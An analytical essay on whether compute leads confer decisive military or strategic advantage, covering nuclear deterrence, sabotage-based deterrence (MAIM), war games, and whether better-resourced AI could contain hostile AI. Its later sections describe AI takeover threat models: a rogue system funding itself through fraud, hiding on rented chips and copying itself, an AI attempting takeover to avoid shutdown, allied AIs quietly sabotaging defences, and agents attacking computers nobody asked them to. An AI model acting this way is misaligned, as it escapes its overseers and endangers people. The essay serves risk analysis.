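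Most estimates put the United States only three to nine months ahead of China. If military progress were ten times as fast as before, that lead would be worth two and a half to seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. Progress would have to be 80 times as fast for a three-month lead to be worth 20 years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be enough if AI improved so quickly that one side had far superhuman systems while the other's were only about as capable as people.

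The Gulf War is his main historical evidence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. But the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone didn't produce such a one-sided result. Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and the coalition did so much damage because it had both better equipment and more skill.

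The victory also gave the coalition little control over Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. After the United States overthrew him in 2003, it spent years fighting insurgents who had far weaker weapons. An old rule of thumb for occupying a hostile country is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, an occupier of China would need 28 million. Aschenbrenner expects robots to be able to police a population and put down any rebellion. That would solve this problem, but the Gulf War is not evidence that robots could do it.

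### What faster growth would add

Rapid economic growth would help the leader most if its rival couldn't match it. Suppose two economies start level, and AI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years the first is about ten times as large. But if the second gets the same technology one year after the first and then grows equally fast, the first stays only 26% larger. Even with a delay of three years, the first is only about twice as large. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage early or stop the technology from spreading.

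Theft is one way AI capabilities could spread to rival states. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could steal American algorithms or finished models unless American laboratories become much more secure.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

A weaker state with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible damage even if it would lose a war. Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove this threat. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

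The attacker would need an extraordinarily high success rate. Suppose a rival has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly China's stockpile, and a surprise attack destroys each one with a probability of 99%. If defences then stop 90% of the survivors, each warhead has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%

If the defences stop 99% of the survivors instead, the chance is about 6%. The calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. But a single undetected submarine could carry dozens of warheads, so the main danger may be one large failure, which could destroy many cities.

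The rival can also use AI to hide its weapons. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) contrasts the fear that superintelligence could prompt a disarming strike with the more cautious view of scholars such as Edward Geist. Geist has argued that AI could make deception easier, for example by helping a state produce convincing decoys. Even if the leader had better AI, it would have to find nearly every weapon, because its rival would need to save only a few.

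Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as an example of improved missile defence. Defenders stopped about 99% of some 300 weapons, but more than half of the 300 were slow drones. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, which are much faster, and more than 30 hit a single Israeli air base. Israel could absorb that damage because the missiles didn't carry nuclear warheads.

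### Factories, sensors and munitions

Weapons have to be manufactured as well as designed, and expanding production can be slow. The United States made about 14,000 artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It aimed to make 100,000 a month by late 2025, but by the middle of that year it was making only about 40,000. Engineers already knew how to make shells, so better science would have helped little. The delays came from building plants, installing machines and finding suppliers of explosives.

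A thousand interceptors for each of 600 warheads would be 600,000 interceptors. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, and these can't stop intercontinental missiles. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take ten years to make 600,000. If robot factories could double production every three months, it would take three years. So the case for a decisive lead depends both on how good the designs are and on how fast factories can build more factories.

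Sensors have limits too. Light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Software can get more out of the sound a microphone records, but it can't recover a signal that never reached the microphone. If the background noise is random, averaging readings reduces it only by a factor of the square root of their number. Detecting a signal a tenth as strong then takes about 100 times as many readings, and someone has to place and power the extra sensors.

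These limits slow the leader down but do not mean it would fail, and they apply least to cyberattacks, which need no factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might hack a rival's forces and shut them down before anyone has built new weapons. To work, the attacks would have to reach systems that armed forces often keep off the internet, and disable enough of them at once to prevent retaliation.

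### Inventing a technology and adopting it

The country that invents a military technology does not always benefit most from it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that adopting an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but Japan and the United States did more to develop fleets around them. France had plenty of good tanks in 1940, many with thicker armour than German ones. Germany still won, partly because it concentrated its tanks and gave them radios.

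Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which covers three industrial revolutions. Technologies such as electricity can be useful almost everywhere, but companies take decades to reorganise around them. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most, and that this takes large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine-based production across its industry.

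RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* applies this view to AI. It recommends that the United States prepare for a "diffusion marathon", a long competition over who uses AI most widely, instead of a sprint to artificial general intelligence. Many people in national security circles expect such a sprint, and expect one country to win it within a few years.

An invented example shows when wide use outweighs a better model. Suppose the leader's AI makes a military unit 50% more effective, but only a fifth of its units use it. The leader gains 10% on average. If the rival's AI makes a unit 40% more effective and four fifths of the rival's units use it, the rival gains 32%. But if the leader's AI makes a unit ten times as effective, the leader gains 180%, even if still only a fifth of its units use it. Horowitz and Ding's argument is therefore strongest if the two sides' AI stays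 fairly similar, as it is now, and weakest if one side makes the kind of leap that Aschenbrenner expects.

AI might also speed up its own adoption. Unlike electric motors, AI systems could redesign the factories that use them, rewriting software, planning new production lines and training staff. Armed forces would still have to test weapons, change how officers command and decide which machines to trust. Historical adoption times are therefore a guide to how long these changes would take if people remain in charge of them, but may be far too long if people don't.

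A RAND paper argues that a country that loses the AI race could still pull ahead later if it is even modestly better at handling AI accidents. This ability matters more when accidents are more serious and spread more easily through infrastructure and supply chains.

### A weaker rival's threat of sabotage

The argument for decisive advantage assumes that the weaker side waits while the leader finishes its work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would instead sabotage any state that sought sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

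The threat would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the clearest reason to attack would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The leader would also be most likely to lose control of its own systems at this point, so even its allies might want to stop it.

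A weaker state can make this threat because breaking an AI project is much easier than building one. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars, are hard to put underground and give off so much heat that they are easy to find. Their chips come from a fragile supply chain. A state with more compute can build AI faster, but it also has more for an attacker to target.

Whether a rival would attack depends on how dangerous it thinks the leader's project is and what it expects an attack to do. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the project will let the leader dominate everyone, and counts that as a loss of 100. An attack with a 50% chance of stopping the project would then reduce the rival's expected loss by 10. If the attack also had a 10% chance of starting a war, which the rival counts as a loss of 80, that risk would add 8 to its expected loss, so attacking would be slightly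 better than waiting. If the attack had only a 30% chance of stopping the project, it would reduce the expected loss by 6, and the rival would do better to wait.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival's project succeeds. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger and a reliable response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need guaranteed retaliation, or even proof of who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing the project is the deterrent.

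Past attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes are a poor guide to what would happen if one great power attacked another's data centres. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons already and could use them to respond to an attack on a data centre.

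### Detection and red lines

A state can't respond to a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state may miss a rival's breakthrough, or may wrongly believe one has happened and attack needlessly.

False alarms could outnumber real ones even if a state has good spies. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival starts a recursion. The state's spies would notice a real one 90% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 27% of alarms would then be real, so a state that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that had not started a recursion.

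Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are doing. Even with access to a laboratory, it is hard to measure how much AI is speeding up the laboratory's research, as METR found at Anthropic.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the ones about red lines hardest to meet. The paper points out that a developer can automate research a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. General improvements in programming also make a model better at AI research, even if its developer wasn't aiming for that. Once outsiders could recognise full automation, they might have little time to respond.

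Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, rather than the days or weeks that one critic, David Abecassis, fears. They also answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. The power grid is an easier case, however, because everyone would notice if it failed. Better inspections would help, but MIRI considers that argument circular, because states would have to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, and the threat wouldn't be believable until they knew what was happening inside the data centres.

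MIRI therefore prefers to draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which outsiders can observe more easily. But such a line would also block many harmless uses of AI, and the United States has already built far more data centres than any such line would probably allow.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Tampering with a training run may only delay it, because developers save copies of their work and can restart from an earlier one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are also spread across many sites with different owners and equipment. MIRI concludes that sabotage would usually slow a project down without ending it.

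Delaying the leader could still achieve one of the rival's aims, which is to catch up. If the rival is six months behind and each successful attack delays the leader by two months, three would let it draw level, provided that its own work continues as before. But the leader can sabotage the rival in return, probably with better hacking tools. And if sabotage only slows both projects, it doesn't achieve the purpose of MAIM, which is to prevent superintelligence.

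Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. Their reply gives more reason to think that threats could change how a state develops AI than that they could make it stop.

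Protecting AI laboratories from theft can also weaken deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, because measures that keep out thieves will usually keep out saboteurs as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a serious escalation, whereas Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to lock down as soon as possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which otherwise regards deterrence as promising, warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left.

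Sabotage might also become routine. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a game-theory model of the United States and China. It finds that mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth, but that each country still does best by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first make the rivalry less stable. These results follow from the model's assumed payoffs, so they show only that such a trap is possible.

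Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but blame them on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM. They argue that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would make sabotage less likely to lead to war. This is a fair reply to the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but they don't show that states would keep to the agreed steps once one side believed it was about to lose everything.

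Other proposals would make a rival's lead less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest building enough resilience to survive a period when a rival is ahead. Cold War powers similarly put missiles in submarines so that neither side had to fire first for fear of losing them. This approach works only if superintelligence can't defeat the protection, and Aschenbrenner thinks it could.

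### Simulation games

Researchers also study these conflicts through role-playing games. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments or technology companies trying to develop advanced AI. A game usually has at least four teams, for example the United States, China and two large companies. Organisers ran 43 games over about four years with players from government, industry and universities, and the facilitators later described what tended to happen.

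Teams usually raced, and tried to gather as many AI researchers, chips and data as they could. When something disrupted the supply of chips, AI development slowed but didn't stop, and relations between the teams became less stable. American companies and their government often disagreed about autonomous weapons but usually reached a deal over policy or resources. Teams also made international agreements, but these were often fragile.

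The AI Futures Project ran about 25 similar exercises while writing its scenario *AI 2027*. According to MIRI, the United States and China have often secretly sabotaged each other's projects in such games, which slowed both projects. The MIRI essay's author had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, but said the sample was limited.

All these results depend on the designers' assumptions. If the rules let AI researchers speed up their own work, races tend to end quickly. If the facilitator decides that a cyberattack delays a project by three months, no team can stop a project that way. In a Japanese war game a month before the Battle of Midway in 1942, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two aircraft carriers. A senior officer reduced the damage, but the Americans sank four carriers in the battle itself.

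The players also differ from real leaders. No one dies if they start a war, and most of them chose to attend an event about the dangers of AI. The organisers designed *Intelligence Rising* partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Much of the evidence also comes from the recollections of facilitators, who may remember dramatic games best.

Forty-three games is also a small sample. Even if every one had ended in a race, the true share of games that end some other way could still be as high as 7%, and that figure would apply only to the game. Organisers could learn more about compute by randomly giving teams unequal amounts of it and recording who wins. They would need about 200 games to reliably distinguish a 60% chance of winning from a 50% chance.

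## Whether better-resourced AI could contain hostile AI

A hostile AI system might act independently of any state, as OpenAI agents did in 2026 when they attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. Its opponents would have no government to bargain with and no territory to threaten. But it would start with far fewer chips than the companies and states trying to stop it, and some people think this disadvantage would be enough to defeat it.

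### The optimistic argument

AI pioneer Yann LeCun expects AI systems to have no drive to dominate unless someone builds it into them. When an interviewer asked what would happen if someone did, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI" (Perrigo, *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*). He said smarter, well-behaved systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

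LeCun's argument was about smarter systems. The version that relies on compute adds that law-abiding companies and governments own nearly all of the world's AI chips, so they can train better models and run more copies of them than a hostile system could.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a different reason for optimism. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. He wants them to work whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His argument depends on defence being cheap and widely available, but not on defenders having more compute.

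In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, a superintelligent system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin (2025) objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives one system enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

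The claim that better-resourced AI would contain hostile AI has four premises:

1. Law-abiding owners keep far more compute than a hostile system can get.
2. They use enough of it for defence, and soon enough.
3. Defence doesn't take vastly more resources than attack.
4. The defenders' own AI systems are on their side.

### How much compute a hostile system could get

A hostile AI system needs chips to run on, and money or stolen passwords to get them. It also has to stay hidden to keep them. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR estimated that AI agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the proceeds of one type of email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment.

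A hostile system that earned $300 million a year and rented H100 chips at $2 an hour could keep about 17,000 of them running. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 has more than 1,300 times as much computing power. A single large theft could pay for more chips. In the October 2026 theft from Binance, the thieves took about $3.5 billion that nobody blocked. That would rent about 200,000 H100s for a year, if the thieves could launder the money and find companies willing to rent to them.

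Hiding would limit how a hostile system used its chips. It could run copies of a finished model on small groups of chips rented under many names. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, which is much harder to hide. A hostile system could therefore copy itself more easily than it could improve itself, although it could steal or download a better model.

A side's initial resources can be a poor predictor of what it will control later. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital with the help of a smallpox epidemic and tens of thousands of local allies. Most small forces that attack large empires lose, so the case shows only that such a victory is possible. A hostile AI could also gain resources during a conflict by hiring people, deceiving them or taking over their machines. If it starts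 with 1 unit of compute against the defenders' 1,000 and captures 1% of theirs, their advantage falls from 1,000:1 to 90:1.

Defenders could also try to limit everyone's access to compute. If liability rules were not enough, Buterin would favour having a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The bodies could not approve only some of the chips.

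Such a pause would stop a hostile system running on rented industrial chips. But the design leaves out consumer hardware, so a hostile system running on home computers would keep its 1 unit of compute while the defenders fell from 1,000 units to 10. A pause is therefore better suited to preventing the development of a hostile system than to fighting one that has already spread.

### How much of the defenders' compute would defend

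Most of the world's AI chips are used to answer customers' questions or train new models. Suppose the defenders own 1,000 times as much compute as a hostile system but spend only 1% of it on defence. The ratio of compute used in the contest is then 10 to 1. The table shows how this changes the defenders' chance of winning one round under the ratio formula, with a decisiveness of 1.

| Defenders' use of their compute | Working ratio | Defenders' chance |
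|---|---|---|
| All of it defends one target | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% defends one target | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1% defends ten targets equally, and the attacker chooses one | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10% defends ten targets equally, and the attacker chooses one | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Even a 91% chance of winning each round is poor protection if the defenders have to win every round. The rows with ten targets assume that each target needs its own guards, but some defences can be shared. For example, one software fix can protect every user who installs it.

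The defenders could commit a larger share of their compute in an emergency, but a delay would shrink their advantage if the hostile system was growing. Suppose they have 1,000 units of compute and are using 1% of it against a hostile system that starts with 1 unit and doubles its compute every month. If they raise their share to 20% after one month, they have 200 units against 2, or 100 to 1. If they take six months to agree, they have 200 against 64, or about 3 to 1. Just before that later increase, they are using 10 units against the hostile system's 64.

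The law can also slow defenders down. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, points out that defenders have to obey the law, so LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to act. If it found a hostile copy on a hospital's server in another country, it couldn't just break in and delete the copy. Someone would have to persuade the hospital or a court, while the hostile copy could move to another server without permission.

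The response to a 2021 hack of Microsoft's email software shows that defenders who obey the law can act, but not instantly. More than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks, a US court let the FBI remove malicious programs from hundreds of privately owned servers without telling the owners first. The operation didn't repair the flaws that had let the attackers in.

Defenders also have powers that a hostile system lacks. Governments can freeze bank accounts, seize servers and order cloud companies to check their customers. To make defenders invest earlier, Buterin suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or a power company would then have a financial reason to secure its machines, even if it thought an attack was more likely to hurt other people.

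### Whether attack is easier than defence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that attack may be far easier than defence. An out-of-control system could steal, lie, start a war or cause a blackout, and it wouldn't have to get people with different beliefs and goals to agree on a plan. Defenders have to prevent all of this while keeping society running. If causing damage takes a thousandth of the resources needed to prevent it, defenders with 1,000 times the attacker's resources have no advantage.

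A hostile system may still have a reason to limit the damage. If it depends on people for electricity and new chips, destroying civilisation would destroy the system too. This protects people only until machines can supply both, and only from a system that acts to preserve itself.

Buterin replies to the pessimists one type of attack at a time. For airborne diseases, he guesses that better air quality could cut transmission fourfold, telling people quickly when they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it 18-fold. In a population without immunity, someone with measles infects about 15 others. With these measures, they would infect 0.8 on average, so an outbreak would die out.

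The result depends on how widely people adopt the measures. If a disease spreads to R people per case and the measures apply to a share c of transmission, the new number is

R × (1 − c + c/18)

To bring this below 1, c has to be about 99% for measles and 71% for a disease that spreads to three people per case. Buterin accepts that deploying such defences quickly looks unrealistic today, but argues that a world with superhuman AI would also be much better at building and installing things. His estimate covers airborne diseases and leaves out other weapons, such as tiny drones.

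Buterin is also more optimistic about software than many security experts, as he acknowledges. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent tool for finding flaws would find many, but developers with such tools could find the flaws before releasing their programs. Early access to strong models gives defenders the same advantage. Buterin expects flaws to remain where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, or where security isn't important enough to pay for. He thinks the systems that keep people alive could avoid both problems.

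He would counter AI persuasion by giving people their own AI systems, which would be loyal to them and run on their own devices. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from a slightly weaker system that could point out the persuader's tricks. Getting this help to everyone would take a long time, but politicians, civil servants and programmers could have it sooner.

These defences have to survive a combined attack. Buterin says this requires local authorities the hostile system doesn't control, defences it can't hack all at once, and sources of information it can't dominate to the point where nobody wants to resist. Owning more chips doesn't guarantee any of these. A country with an enormous amount of compute could still run all its police, hospitals and power stations on one company's software.

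A defence that often fails might still prevent an attack. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful. Suppose such a system values its present position at 80, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It would expect to gain by attacking only if its chance of success was above 80%.

Deterrence is much less effective against a system with nothing to lose. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down might attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail. If waiting is worth nothing to the system, a 5% chance of success is enough reason to try. These early attempts would come from relatively weak systems, so defenders would be more likely to stop them and could learn from them. The essay also notes that an AI might attack because it had misjudged its chances,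 or might pursue a smaller goal than taking over the world.

### When the defenders' systems share the fault

Deploying more AI systems for defense helps only if they actually defend. In response to LeCun's argument, Byrnes objects that there may be no powerful good AIs at first, because nobody may know how to make one that reliably does what people want. If so, every developer's best system might have harmful goals, and the developer with the most compute would run the most copies of a dangerous system.

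Even a partial overlap would greatly change the balance of compute. Suppose again that the defenders have 1,000 units of compute and a hostile system has 1. If a tenth of the defenders' units run models with the same fault, and those models join the hostile system, it has 101 units and the defenders have 900. If the defenders use 1% of their remaining compute for defence, they have 9 units against 101. The owners could switch off the affected machines, but they would first have to notice the fault.

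Shared faults also limit what a defender can gain from several independent-looking safeguards. Suppose a hostile action gets past each defending system 10% of the time, and there is also a 5% chance that it exploits a fault common to all of them. With n systems, the chance that it gets past them all is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^n

This is 14.5% with one system and 5.1% with three. With a thousand systems it is still 5%, because extra copies don't remove the shared fault.

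Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Wrong answers on a test are very different from hostile goals, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often models would turn against people together. But it is a reason not to treat ten companies' models as ten independent defenders. The similarity could increase if laboratories train models on each other's outputs.

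Defenders could also fail because they depend on AI to build their defences. A comment in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the best AI systems in the AI Futures Project's scenario are all allied. If a vaccine or a sensor could stop their takeover, these systems could fail to develop it or deliver a poor version. People would then own the factories and chips but be unable to trust what was made with them.

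Using different designs, training data and suppliers should lower this danger, though it may reduce performance somewhat. A slightly weaker system without the best system's flaw could be more useful for defense than a thousand more copies of the best system.

### One dominant system or many

Buterin opposes letting the most responsible developer race ahead and use its lead to protect everyone. He thinks defence is unrealistic when one developer is far ahead, because nobody else can build countermeasures if the leading system turns out to be hostile. He would rather have several developers stay close to each other. He considers armed forces the most likely source of a disaster because he expects them to try to exempt themselves from safety rules.

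More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Fogelson and colleagues note that if one hostile system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk depends most on the worst system anyone can run. If many systems can combine to defend people, the average system matters more, and the spread of powerful AI could make the world safer.

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's system has a 1% chance of being hostile. If one developer dominates, there is a 1% chance of a hostile system that nobody can stop. If 100 developers are roughly level and their faults are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one system is hostile, and the expected number is one. The world with 100 developers is safer only if the other systems can contain each hostile one at least 99% of the time.

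The comparison changes if racing for dominance makes the leader careless. If the leader's system has a 10% chance of being hostile, while each of the 100 developers' systems still has a 1% chance, the other systems need to contain a hostile one only about 90% of the time. But the 100 developers might also be racing each other, which could raise their risk.

Developers may also not stay evenly matched. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin himself doubted that they would, because a sudden leap could let one of them take over everything. AI that speeds up its own research could cause such a leap.

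### More compute and less assurance

A race can leave its leader with the most compute but little reason to trust its own systems. Suppose a laboratory quadruples its compute but cuts the share it uses for safety from 20% to 5% so that it can release models sooner. It does the same amount of safety work as before, but on a more capable and less familiar model. The laboratory has extended its lead over rivals, but it probably knows less about what its model might do.

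Extra compute can provide some kinds of assurance. OpenAI used it to train GPT-Red, which made later models much harder to attack. But that work protects models from misuse by outsiders, and a protected model could still have harmful goals of its own. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that those who dismiss the danger can't show a way to satisfactorily control even today's advanced general-purpose systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found in tests with language models that oversight by weaker models generally succeeds less often as the capability gap grows.

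Haste makes this worse because some safety work takes time no matter how many chips a laboratory has. Researchers have to understand unexpected results, and some faults may appear only after months of use. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can be only as careful as its lead allows. A laboratory six months ahead could spend four extra months studying a new model and still release it two months before its rival. With a three-month lead, the same work would delay the release until a month after its rival's.
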